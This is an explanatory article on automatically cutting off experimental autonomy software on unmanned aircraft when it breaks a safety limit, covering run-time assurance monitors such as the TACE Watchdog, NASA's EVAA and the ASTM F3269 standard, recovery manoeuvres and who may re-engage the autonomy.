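# Automatic termination of autonomy on unmanned aircraft when a safety limit is broken

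## What is terminated when a test autonomy breaks a safety limit?

Automatic termination of autonomy is a safety measure for flight tests in which experimental software (the autonomy under test) decides where and how an unmanned aircraft flies. Before the flight, testers set safety limits that the aircraft must not cross, such as an edge of airspace, a minimum altitude or a maximum bank angle. A separate component, the safety monitor, compares the aircraft's state with these limits throughout the flight. It takes control away from the autonomy at a trip threshold, which is set somewhat inside the limit. Engineers class this as run-time assurance, the practice of keeping an unproven function safe by monitoring it in flight and switching to a trusted one when needed.

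The US Air Force has used such cut-offs on a 50-pound drone and on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet in the largest of the US military's five unmanned aircraft classes. More autonomous jets are reaching flight test. Daleo (2026), in *Northrop Grumman’s Talon Blue Conducts First Autonomous Flight*, reported on the YFQ-48A, a candidate for the Air Force's programme to fly uncrewed jets alongside crewed fighters.

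Termination usually ends only the software's authority over the aircraft, which keeps flying.

### One boundary violation, step by step

On 20 July 2023, a test team at Duke Field, north of Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, deliberately made a small drone, an Osprey MK III, break a safety limit. DVIDS, the US military's media service, described the test in *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*.

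Human operators launched the drone and then switched control to the autonomy on board, which the team had programmed to leave the permitted airspace. The edge of that airspace was a geofence, a boundary that the system stores as coordinates. The safety monitor, the "Watchdog" of a test system called TACE, sat between the autonomy and the rest of the aircraft. As the drone approached the geofence, the Watchdog disengaged the autonomy, removing its authority to command the aircraft, and then sent the drone to a safe point inside the boundary. The drone flew there under the control of its autopilot, the trusted lower-level system that keeps an aircraft stable and carries out commands such as waypoints, headings or turn rates. This flight was the recovery action, the trusted manoeuvre that follows a disengagement.

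The same thing happened each time the drone was about to cross the limit. The 20 July flight was the first of five, flown over three days for a total of 2.7 hours. Because the team staged the violations, the flights are evidence that the cut-off works against breaches its designers expected, but they provide little evidence about unexpected ones. Unexpected breaches are the reason for building the cut-off, since the Air Force wanted a place where outside developers could try new code quickly. *U.S.A.F. Tests New Navigation Software on Osprey MK III Drone* (2025) reports that the aircraft did not fly with another developer's software until August 2025.

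### Disengagement, ending the test, ending the flight

Termination usually means disengagement, which is also its narrowest meaning. The software loses control of the aircraft, and a pilot or another system flies it instead. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe the preparations for the XQ-58A's July 2023 flights under neural networks. If speed or altitude passed a set bound, the aircraft's own safety mechanism would disable the network, bring the aircraft to zero roll and zero pitch, steady it at its current speed, and give control to a remote pilot on the ground.

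Ending the test is a separate decision from taking control away from the autonomy, and people usually make it. According to *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018), once the Watchdog has taken over, the test may undergo a "soft" termination, or it may be suspended while the test director assesses the situation and decides on what conditions it can resume. The director may move on to the next scenario or repeat the current one with small changes, such as having other vehicles follow different paths. The autonomy can therefore lose control to the Watchdog and regain it a few minutes later. A test director can also call off a test because of weather or nearby traffic while the autonomy is behaving well.

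"Soft" marks the contrast with flight termination, which deliberately ends the flight itself to protect people on the ground or in the air, for example by cutting the engine or forcing a descent. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a common standard for US military test ranges, defines a flight termination system as all the components on board that can end the flight in a controlled manner. It recommends an independent, highly reliable system of this kind "if necessary" to make sure that the vehicle does not leave its airspace. Under the same document, range staff choose between aborting, returning to base and terminating.

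Demonstrations with small drones show the difference. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a language model commands drones through a software server. In one flight, the server received a target 30 metres outside the geofence and refused it. The drone held its position and later landed normally. In the kill-switch demonstrations, an operator flipped a switch on the radio transmitter and the drones fell. One rolled before coming to rest and was undamaged, but the same result can't be counted on with a 50-pound aircraft or a jet.

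Flight termination is the last resort because it sacrifices the aircraft, which then has to come down somewhere. Testers keep it available for cases where disengaging the autonomy would not help. For example, if the aircraft still has power but no longer responds to any command, no other system can take control from the autonomy. The Range Commanders Council calls this condition "undirected flight" and expects ranges to have a procedure for it.

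Losing the radio connection between the aircraft and its operators, known as lost link, does not by itself call for flight termination. Many aircraft have a routine that flies them home when the link drops, and the Council asks ranges to verify that this routine keeps the aircraft inside its assigned airspace.

### Autonomy and autopilot

Cutting off the autonomy works only because two different systems share the flying. The autonomy under test does the planning. According to Lutz and colleagues, an autonomous system typically receives a high-level directive from a human commander and then works out its own course of action from its picture of the world. In TACE, it outputs a waypoint, a position for the aircraft to fly to. The autopilot then moves the control surfaces many times a second to keep the aircraft upright and fly it to the waypoint.

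The autonomy can be cut off because the autopilot flies to any waypoint it receives, whatever its source. The monitor can stop the autonomy's waypoints and send the holding point instead. If a single program both chose the route and kept the aircraft stable, switching it off would leave the aircraft with no control.

Designers can also give the autonomy lower-level control of the aircraft. The networks on the XQ-58A commanded roll rate, throttle and normal load factor (roughly, how hard the aircraft pulls in a turn) rather than waypoints, and the aircraft's flight computer turned those commands into control surface movements. An autonomy with this kind of control can leave the aircraft banked and diving when control is taken from it, so the XQ-58A's recovery levelled the aircraft before handing it to the pilot.

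The autopilot is trusted only relative to the software above it. It has usually flown many more hours than that software, but it may still fall short of a formal safety standard. In NASA flight tests of safety functions for drones in urban areas, Ancel et al. (2024) class the autopilot as unassured and run their functions independently of it, so a monitor that can only send commands to the autopilot would not be enough for them. Most test teams accept the autopilot as the fallback and rely on other layers in case it fails.

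### The people around the cut-off

The test director, who runs the test, sets the limits in TACE beforehand and chooses the remedy for each violation, so the Watchdog carries out a decision that a human has already made. The title for this role varies. The contents list of Demsher (2025), *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, the guide for Edwards Air Force Base in California, equates the test director with the project engineer, and the XQ-58A team had a "test conductor" who started and aborted test points.

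A safety pilot is responsible for taking over from the autonomy, either from the cockpit or from the ground. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes both arrangements on one two-seat light aeroplane, which can fly with or without someone on board. A safety pilot in the cockpit could disengage the autonomy and fly by stick and rudder. In remotely piloted flights, a pilot at the ground station could take manual control. The XQ-58A had a remote pilot in this role, an operator for the autonomy, and a pilot in a chase aircraft who reported weather and traffic by voice.

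The range safety officer is the official at a test range with authority to stop a flight that endangers people or property. The test director wants data from the autonomy, whereas range safety exists to protect the public, people and property on the range, and other aircraft, according to the Range Commanders Council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019). The range commander has the final word on what flies there. Ranges prefer to keep hazardous flights over unpopulated land. Where a range cannot do that and relies on a numerical estimate of risk, the Council's 2018 criteria call for fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours.

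At Edwards, any test with an unmanned aircraft needs a range safety operational plan, and a safety review board evaluates what each aircraft will do if it loses its control link. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) reports that either the test director or the range safety officer can add or change a TACE boundary during the flight.

### Why testers do not rely on checking the software first

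It would be simpler to establish before take-off that the autonomy will never break a limit. D'Amico and Young (2018) recall in *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* that customers often asked their group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to "prove" that its autonomy had no fatal flaw. These requests led the group to rethink how to test autonomous systems in general, and TACE came out of that work.

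Engineers of ordinary aviation software write down requirements for what the system must do in each condition, build it, and test it against that list. Scheidt and colleagues argue that no such list can exist for an autonomous system, because the table of conditions and correct responses is "intractably large". For example, suppose that only ten things matter, such as wind, fuel and the positions of a few other aircraft, and that each can take ten values. That makes ten billion combinations, and a computer that simulated one every second would need more than 300 years to finish.

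Faster computers would shrink that figure, but nobody could list in advance every situation that matters. Scheidt and colleagues use a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. An automatic system answers a stimulus with a response its designers chose, while an autonomous system uses a problem-solving method to work out its response as it runs. An autonomous system's behaviour also depends on how other vehicles and people react to it, and its operators may change its goals in mid-flight. Some of the situations that matter arise only through those interactions.

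Learned controllers are harder to check than conventional code. In conventional code, a reviewer can find the lines that fulfil a requirement, but a neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted in training, and no particular number corresponds to "stay above the minimum altitude". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point to notable work on networks with provable safety properties, but judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. The XQ-58A networks had also learned to fly in simulation, which never matches the real aircraft exactly. Their developers trained them to stay within limits, but the test team still fitted automatic trips. When that team analysed the hazards with specialists from MIT, it treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time".

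Costello, Jewell and Xu wrote in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (2020) that no method existed for certifying an autonomous vehicle to make the decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

A monitor avoids much of this because it does not depend on how the autonomy works. It needs the aircraft's state, the limits and a safe action to take next. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can verify such a mechanism more easily than the controller it guards, that verification does not get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that they need not repeat it whenever the controller changes. The last point may matter most for a team that loads new software every week. Hobbs and colleagues also state that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the controller and does not replace it. Teams still simulate their software and run it on the real hardware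 on the ground, and they fly with a monitor because those checks leave some risk that they cannot measure.

### What the cut-off does not do

The monitor enforces only the limits that someone wrote down. An autonomy can search the wrong valley for an hour at a permitted altitude and bank angle without causing a trip. Scheidt and colleagues hold that an autonomous system should be measured by its effect on the goals of the operation, and a flight without violations is almost no evidence of that effect.

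A limit also covers only the hazard it was set for. In *When failsafes become unsafe*, published by AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, a drone pilot describes steering a small multirotor by hand through gaps in the trees until it reached a pre-programmed distance limit. The fail-safe took over as designed, climbed to five metres, headed straight for home and hit the trees before the pilot could override it. Neither the distance limit nor the recovery action took account of branches.

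The XQ-58A analysis found similar gaps in a far more elaborate system. The aircraft clipped each command from the network to a permitted range, but it did not check combinations of commands or keep a history that would reveal a growing oscillation. Bowers and Thomas concluded that the aircraft's safety mechanisms would not prevent every likely problem. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to cover the gaps with extra test procedures, which they say tend to be heavy-handed.

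## How does a monitor take control from the autonomy?

In the usual design, the safety monitor controls a switch that sits between the autonomy and the autopilot. The switch normally passes the autonomy's commands to the autopilot, but when a safety limit is broken, it passes commands from a trusted source instead. Engineers first developed this arrangement for factories.

### From factory upgrades to an aircraft standard

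The original problem was how to replace software in a running plant. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The factory never adopted it, because the last attempt to change the control program had halted production at a cost of thousands of dollars. Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

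The Simplex architecture lets a complex new controller run the plant while a simple, trusted one can take over. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, in an enclosure where it can reorder the items but cannot add, change or delete any. If it finishes on time and a quick check shows that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct even if the fast program fails.

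Flight commands are harder to check, because no quick test shows whether a command to turn left is correct. Simplex therefore accepts a command if the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, a crewed airliner with a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the second controller can handle.

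In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term "run time assurance" for this approach to a 2013 study at the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2017 ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, adapted the approach to drones in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269). ASTM lists the 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as the active edition. The revision allows a monitor to check the autonomy's commands as well as the aircraft's state, and adds rules for systems with several monitors.

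### The parts of the standard design

In the standard, the autonomy under test is a "complex function", which means any function that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance.

| Part | What it does | Must it be trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Commands the aircraft in normal operation | No |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data and passes on only what the other parts can rely on | Yes |
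| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's state, the autonomy's commands or both with the trip thresholds, and selects the source of commands | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source and no other | Yes |
| Recovery function | Produces the commands for the recovery action | Yes |

The recovery action must work in the band between the trip threshold and the safety limit. Suppose a drone's geofence lies 1,000 metres from its launch point and the threshold lies at 800. If the drone passes 800 metres, the recovery function takes over and normally brings it back. A strong headwind might instead hold the drone at 900 metres. ASTM still counts that as safe operation, and the recovery function stays in command for as long as necessary. If the drone passes 1,000 metres, the whole system has failed, even if the monitor detected the breach and the switch moved.

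A fault in any trusted part can defeat the cut-off. For example, a false position reading can hide a breach, and a stuck switch leaves the autonomy in command. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the evidence these parts need depends on the autonomy's job. Designers identify the assurance level that conventional software would need to do that job, then hold the trusted parts to the same level. If the job is safety-critical and calls for the highest level, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach it.

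A monitor is practical only if it and the other trusted parts are much simpler than the autonomy, because a monitor as intricate as the software it guards would be just as hard to verify. A geofence monitor is easy to keep simple, since it only has to work out whether a point lies inside a polygon. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) questions whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than a learned component. This is most doubtful where the hazard itself is hard to detect. If an autonomy uses cameras to avoid other aircraft, its monitor also has to locate those aircraft, and giving the monitor its own image-recognition network would create the same verification problem.

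Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that depends less on the quality of the recovery function. The system repeatedly simulates a recovery from the aircraft's current state and stores the latest one that ends safely. If a new simulation ends unsafely, the aircraft flies the stored recovery. A poor recovery function would make the monitor take control early rather than cause accidents, provided that the simulation matches the real aircraft.

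Monitors and recovery functions also work only in certain conditions. A terrain monitor may have a map of only one valley, and a recovery by climbing may work only below a certain weight. ASTM therefore has designers work out two sets of conditions: M, where at least one monitor reliably detects misbehaviour, and R, where at least one recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. The designer must allow the system to operate only where the two overlap, M ∩ R. Operating in the overlap doesn't guarantee safety, because the monitor may detect one hazard while the recovery function deals with another. Nagarajan and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery at every operating point.

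### The switching logic

ASTM leaves the programming to the designer. This pseudocode shows one simple version, which runs many times a second.

```
active = NONE                    # the trip now in force, if any

repeat:
    state   = read_sensors()
    command = latest_command_from_autonomy()

    if state is missing, out of date or inconsistent:
        trip = BAD_DATA
    else if state is past a trip threshold:
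        trip = LIMIT
    else if command is too old, or its counter has stopped:
        trip = SILENT_AUTONOMY
    else:
        trip = NONE

    if trip is more serious than active:
        active   = trip
        recovery = choose_recovery(trip)
    else if trip is NONE and release_condition_holds():
        active = NONE

    if active is NONE:
        send command to the autopilot
    else:
        send recovery to the autopilot
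```

The data check comes first because comparing a wrong position with a threshold is useless. In the standard, the input manager does this check. It can reject impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and test independent measurements against a model of how the aircraft moves. For example, if a drone's top speed is 30 metres a second, two positions taken a second apart cannot be 500 metres apart.

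If data are missing, the monitor cannot tell whether the aircraft is near a limit. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls crewed F-16 fighters out of dives, stands down when a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a faulty navigation system, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Standing down is acceptable there because a pilot has the controls. On an uncrewed test aircraft, it would leave the untrusted software in command, so the monitor should take control from the autonomy when there is a data fault. The recovery must then work without the missing data. An aircraft that has lost its position data cannot fly back to a holding point, but it may still be able to fly a level turn using its attitude sensors.

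The autonomy can also fail by no longer sending commands, or its main program may freeze while a communication program keeps repeating the last one. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for a "heartbeat", a regular signal showing that a component is still running. The counter in the pseudocode serves as a heartbeat because the autonomy's main program raises it with each new command, so an autonomy that has good reason to repeat a waypoint does not cause a trip. How quickly the monitor must react depends on what the autonomy controls. A drone with a stale waypoint can fly to it and circle, but an aircraft with a stale roll-rate command, the kind the XQ-58A's networks gave, would keep rolling.

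The variable `active` stops the switch from returning control to the autonomy as soon as the aircraft comes back inside the threshold. Otherwise, the autonomy might steer straight out again. ASTM tells designers to prevent this rapid switching, known as chattering. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if it keeps the recovery in force until a separate release condition holds.

### Keeping the monitor independent

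The monitor matters most when something has gone wrong with the autonomy, and the fault may extend to the computer it runs on. Sha requires that faults in the complex software never corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always run on time. Both conditions are hard to guarantee when the two share a processor. Autonomy software stuck in a loop can use up the processor's time, so that the monitor runs late or not at all, and a memory error can overwrite the stored limits. Sha's group proposed putting the trusted controller on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure directly, so that faults in the operating system would not affect it.

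If the monitor and the autonomy's computer share a power supply, one electrical fault can disable both. A separate supply can fail too, so the switch should disconnect the autonomy by default when it receives no signal from the monitor. ASTM requires designers to detect and handle failures of the trusted parts, but it does not prescribe how.

Navigation is the hardest thing to separate between the autonomy and the monitor. If they share a satellite receiver whose position is wrong by 300 metres, the aircraft can fly 300 metres past the geofence without tripping the monitor. A second receiver protects against a fault in the first, but jamming affects both. A different kind of source, such as a camera system that navigates by images of the ground, also guards against jamming. Its extra weight and cost may rule it out on a small drone, so designers often settle for consistency checks.

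NASA runs safety functions independently of the autopilot, so they may also be able to detect problems in the autopilot itself. For example, the system in Ancel, Young and colleagues (2022) tracks the autopilot's state.

### What a recovery action must do

Taking control from the autonomy helps only if the aircraft can still reach safety. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. If a monitor trips only once the aircraft is in a similar position, no recovery function can save the aircraft.

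Let φ(t) be the predicted state of the aircraft t seconds after the recovery begins, and let T be the time the recovery takes. The recovery is acceptable if φ(t) breaks no limit from t = 0 to t = T and φ(T) is a state in which the aircraft can remain. Hobbs and colleagues call a collection of such final states a backup set.

The phrase "breaks no limit" covers every limit, including those unrelated to the trip. A turn away from a geofence can lead into a hillside or a no-fly zone, just as the distance fail-safe led one drone into the trees. Because of this risk, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions. For instance, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when the jet is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

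Where the aircraft can remain depends on how it stays in the air. A multirotor can stop and hover, so its recovery may need little more than braking distance. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving and normally flies a holding circle, which must lie entirely inside the permitted airspace. In a level turn, the circle's radius is v² / (g tan θ), where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and θ is the bank angle. The radius is about 160 metres for a drone flying at 30 metres a second with 30 degrees of bank, and about 4 kilometres for a jet flying at 200 metres a second with 45 degrees.

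Neither kind of aircraft can hold indefinitely, because its fuel or battery runs down and someone has to decide where it lands. Holding is also only a temporary measure for an aircraft that has lost its navigation, because an aircraft that circles at a fixed bank angle without knowing its position drifts with the wind. A wind of 10 metres a second would carry it 3 kilometres in five minutes.

Designers often give the monitor a short list of fixed manoeuvres, which they can verify in advance, instead of having it compute the best escape in flight. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, experimental versions for small drones may consider three or more. Having several options lets the monitor wait longer, since it need not act until the last workable manoeuvre is about to become unavailable.

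The 2017 edition of F3269 separates temporary recoveries, after which the autonomy can regain control, from terminal ones, in which the recovery function keeps control until the flight ends. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a terminal example from a German Aerospace Center study of cargo drones, in which a geofence violation triggers flight termination to keep the aircraft away from populated areas. They also note that flight-test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly use a human safety pilot as a catch-all recovery function. A pilot can respond to problems that no threshold covers, but needs time to notice them and, if on the ground, a working radio link.

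### When several limits trip at once

The pseudocode treats a breach of any limit as the same event, but an aircraft can approach two limits at once, and the remedies may conflict. For example, an air traffic monitor may call for a right turn while a terrain monitor calls for a left turn. ASTM requires an "arbitrator" that picks one recovery when monitors call for different ones. It suggests choosing the recovery with the least risky outcome but does not specify a method.

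NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center built the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) to handle such conflicts. Mark Skoog, who led the work, described it in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard. Skoog argued that one monitor covering all hazards would become as difficult to certify as an artificial intelligence system.

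Each monitor calculates how bad the consequence would be if it did not get control of the aircraft. A component called the "moral compass" compares these values and gives control to the monitor with the highest. The values come from "rules of behaviour", which a regulator or whoever has authority over the airspace can set without changing the rest of the system. *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* (Skoog) classes a drone's collision with another aircraft as loss of life and its collision with the ground as loss of property. If both are imminent, the drone avoids the other aircraft, even if it then hits the ground.

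EVAA began flying in May 2017, on its own research processor. In one demonstration, involving a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, it resolved conflicts between following waypoints, respecting the geofence and avoiding the ground. This is evidence that the ranking works in flight when there are few competing demands. The later design has many more monitors, including ones for weather, people on the ground and privacy, which makes many more conflicts possible.

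When two monitors trigger but only one takes control, it flies the best manoeuvre for its own hazard, even if a slightly worse one would have avoided both hazards. Hobbs and colleagues point to a system for crewed fighters that considers ground and midair collisions together, so it can find a better solution than either monitor would alone. But combining monitors makes the trusted software more complex, which Skoog's design was meant to avoid. Nagarajan and colleagues ask for more research on this kind of arbitration.

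Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes other ways in which EVAA extends the ASTM design. A second switch handles degraded data, so that the monitors can still work in an emergency. A "command coupler" translates a manoeuvre request into instructions for the particular autopilot on board, which makes it easier to move the monitors to another aircraft. Skoog told Aviation Week that EVAA used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and closed airspace. Sharing code leaves less software to verify, but a bug in the shared code could disable several monitors at once.

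*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports that the team moved its tests to linked simulators when the pandemic interrupted the flight programme. Skoog has since taken the approach into industry. Shield AI (2025), a defence company, announced that it was working with his firm on a multi-monitor system, designed to comply with the 2021 standard, for its Hivemind autonomy software.

### Who may re-engage the autonomy

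ASTM requires the monitor to be able to return control to the autonomy, but does not require it to do so after every recovery. Auto GCAS and EVAA both return control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. Returning control immediately suits a fighter pilot, who is normally competent and may only have lost sight of the terrain for a moment. It also suits a delivery drone far from any operator, which would otherwise abandon its flight whenever the monitor intervened unnecessarily.

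In a flight test, a monitor trip is itself evidence that the software may be faulty. The 2017 edition of F3269 suggested treating repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. Hobbs and colleagues list possible conditions for returning control to the autonomy, including a fixed time on the recovery path, arrival in a particular configuration, or a decision by a human operator who has assessed the problem. Test teams have good reason to choose the human decision, which in TACE belongs to the test director. Waiting uses a few minutes of flight time, whereas automatic return could send the aircraft back to the same boundary before anyone understood why it went there.

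Before re-engaging the autonomy, the operator should know what caused the trip and confirm that the aircraft is well inside its thresholds with good sensor data. The operator should also check the autonomy's current command, because if its plan has not kept up with the recovery, its first command may be a sharp turn towards where it expected to be. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when the source of commands changes, both at the original trip and on the return to autonomy. If the radio link is down and nobody can make the decision, the aircraft should stay in its recovery.

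The autonomy must not be able to re-engage itself. Under F3269, only the safety monitor can set the switch, so an operator's request must also go through the monitor, which can reject it while the aircraft is still past a threshold.

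## How does the TACE Watchdog work, and what did its flight tests show?

TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments) is a monitor-and-switch system of the kind F3269 describes. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed it for military test ranges with funding from the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center.

Besides the Watchdog, TACE includes a simulation system that feeds the autonomy imaginary vehicles to react to.

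### From the autonomy to the autopilot

The autonomy sends waypoints to the autopilot only through TACE. TACE also passes the aircraft's position, speed and orientation from the autopilot to the autonomy, which uses them to pick its next waypoint. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog commands the autopilot in place of the autonomy.

According to Lutz and colleagues, the developers call this takeover the "Al Haig button". Alexander Haig was the US Secretary of State who announced that he was in charge after a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981. A ground station shows the test team which limit the aircraft has broken, who is in control and how the recovery is going.

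Fitting TACE to a new aircraft took more work than its inventor had hoped, because the link between TACE and the control software was specific to each type of aircraft. The patent, Scheidt (2016), *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes a "plug-n-play" unit that needs little change to the aircraft. By 2018, APL and the Air Force were rebuilding the Watchdog as a set of services within UxAS, an open Air Force program that plans tasks for teams of drones, so that they could move it between aircraft and between developers' autonomy software.

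### Separate computers, but not separate sensors

The drone in the first TACE flights carried a single small processor board, according to the equipment list in Scheidt and colleagues. Testers at Edwards Air Force Base later asked for more separation between the autonomy and the Watchdog, because an autonomy malfunction could disturb a Watchdog running on the same computer, so APL put each on its own Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

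In the patent, the monitoring unit also has its own radio and navigation sensors, and it can be set to rely only on those sensors. The system that flew at Edwards seems to have been less independent, since Lutz and colleagues write that the Watchdog detected violations from the test aircraft's telemetry. If the aircraft reported a false position, the Watchdog would have used it too. A second set of sensors is hard to fit on a hand-launched drone, but relying on the aircraft's telemetry would be harder to justify on a jet.

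The patent also allows a more lenient rule, under which the test staff define how the vehicle itself should respond to a violation, and the Watchdog takes over only if the vehicle does not respond that way. In the published flight tests, the Watchdog took over immediately. This is safer with unproven software, because the aircraft would keep moving towards the hazard during any wait for the autonomy to correct itself.

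### How the Watchdog picks a remedy

The Watchdog chooses its response with a state machine, a program that defines the conditions the system can be in and the rules for moving between them. APL took the software from its spacecraft work, and *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) traces it to the fault-handling system of NASA's Solar Probe. Mission controllers may need minutes or hours to respond to a fault in space, so the spacecraft has to put itself into a safe condition first.

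On a drone, the state machine checks the telemetry for changes that call for a move to another state, then sends the commands attached to that move. For example, a move from "testing" to "boundary violation" might trigger a command to fly to a holding point. Test staff build the states and moves with a drag-and-drop tool, so they can set different remedies for each test without rewriting the Watchdog.

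The spacecraft software was poorly suited to test ranges. Its designers expected at most one fault at a time, but a drone that turns to avoid another aircraft may cross a boundary as it does so. The program also tracked its state using only the previous state and recent inputs, so its record could stop matching what the aircraft was actually doing.

Lowman and Van Besien proposed a replacement called ModelGraph. Each state is active only while its condition, such as "the aircraft is outside the box", is true. Several states can be active at once. About once a second, the program finds the active states, ranks the unsafe ones by urgency, plans a path to the safest state it can reach, and sends the commands for the next step. If a more urgent hazard appears during a recovery, it changes the path.

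In their simplest example, three programs can steer the aircraft: the autonomy, a path planner and a collision-avoidance routine. A boundary violation goes like this:

1. The aircraft leaves the permitted box, and "boundary violation" becomes active.
2. The Watchdog switches off the autonomy and switches on the path planner, which flies the aircraft back.
3. Once the aircraft is inside the box, "geo-remediated" becomes active, and the Watchdog switches off the planner.
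4. With all three programs off, the aircraft is in the "loitering" state.
5. The Watchdog switches the autonomy back on, and testing resumes.

On a real range, step 5 waits for the test director, but the simulations ran without that pause. In one simulation, a hostile aircraft chased the protected one to the edge of the box, and both crossed the boundary repeatedly before the protected aircraft more or less escaped.

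Early testing also exposed a more basic fault, in which no state was active, so the Watchdog gave no command and the simulated aircraft drifted. The six-state example seems to have a similar gap. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the planner switches on, and if it then comes too close to another aircraft, the avoidance routine switches on as well. Unless the Watchdog has switched one of them off by the time both hazards have passed, both programs are still on, and none of the six conditions describes that combination.

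People can easily miss such gaps when reading a model, but software can search for them. Lowman and Van Besien suggested translating every remedy model into logical statements, such as "at least one state is always active", and using an automatic solver to prove them. The patent also includes a ground check that the limits and responses are consistent before staff load them onto the aircraft. In March 2017 the solver was still a proposal, and the team had not decided between the spacecraft design and ModelGraph. Lutz and colleagues do not say which one flew at Edwards.

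### Soft termination and the native control link

The main benefit of a "soft" termination is that the team can repeat the test. D'Amico told Barton that a test engineer will want to restart the sequence to see whether the software misbehaves the same way and whether the Watchdog catches it again. The engineer also has to find out whether the error came from the autonomy's reasoning or from incorrect information about its surroundings.

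TACE leaves the aircraft's original control link in place. Lutz and colleagues say that direct remote control over this "native" link must remain an option. In the first TACE flights, the two links used separate radios, with TACE on 2.4 gigahertz and the drone's own ground station on 900 megahertz. An operator could therefore still reach the autopilot if the TACE radio failed, and probably also if TACE itself did. The testers checked in flight that ground controllers could take over at any time.

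### Why safety messages go first

The radio link between TACE and the ground carries safety messages, telemetry going down, and descriptions of simulated vehicles going up. It can slow down or drop as the aircraft moves. Scheidt and colleagues describe a program at each end that sorts outgoing messages into three queues. Safety messages go first, then sensor data and telemetry, then reports on the state of the link.

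If an operator presses the emergency stop while telemetry is arriving faster than the radio can send it, TACE delays the stop command by at most one message, which the radio has already started to send. In a single queue, the command would wait behind the whole backlog. If the link drops completely, the program stores messages and sends them when the connection returns. In bench tests with the real hardware, APL deliberately discarded low-priority data, and the safety data still arrived in time.

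The Watchdog does not rely on a radio link because the Watchdog, its limits and its remedies are all on the aircraft. It needs only the aircraft's own data to detect a boundary violation or an excessive bank angle. It also checks for loss of the link. When contact with the ground stops, TACE cuts off the autonomy and sends the aircraft to a holding point.

Keeping a safe distance from other aircraft depends more on the radio. Lutz and colleagues write that the Watchdog receives information about its surroundings from the ground station. In the first flights, the other real vehicles carried their own satellite receivers and radio modules, and the matching modules were on a laptop on the ground. A drone that lost its link would probably not know where those vehicles had gone. Sending it to a holding point that nobody else uses is sensible because it doesn't require knowing where the other vehicles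 are.

D'Amico recommends up to four separate radio networks for testing teams of autonomous aircraft. One connects the aircraft to each other, and testers may want to subject it to jamming and poor reception, as in combat. The others record the information each aircraft had, carry ordinary test data, and serve the safety monitor. If the aircraft's own network also carried the safety messages, a realistic jamming test would also weaken the protection.

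### Provoking a violation without real danger

Testers need to make the autonomy break safety limits, both to check the Watchdog and to learn how the autonomy behaves in difficult conditions. TACE lets them do this by controlling the data that the autonomy receives.

A computer on the ground simulates a set of vehicles. It works out roughly which ones the drone's sensors could detect and sends data on only those to the aircraft, which saves radio capacity. A program on board, the Stimulator, then calculates in more detail what the sensors would register if the vehicles were there. The patent describes inserting these results between the real sensors and the autonomy, so the autonomy receives real and simulated objects in the same stream.

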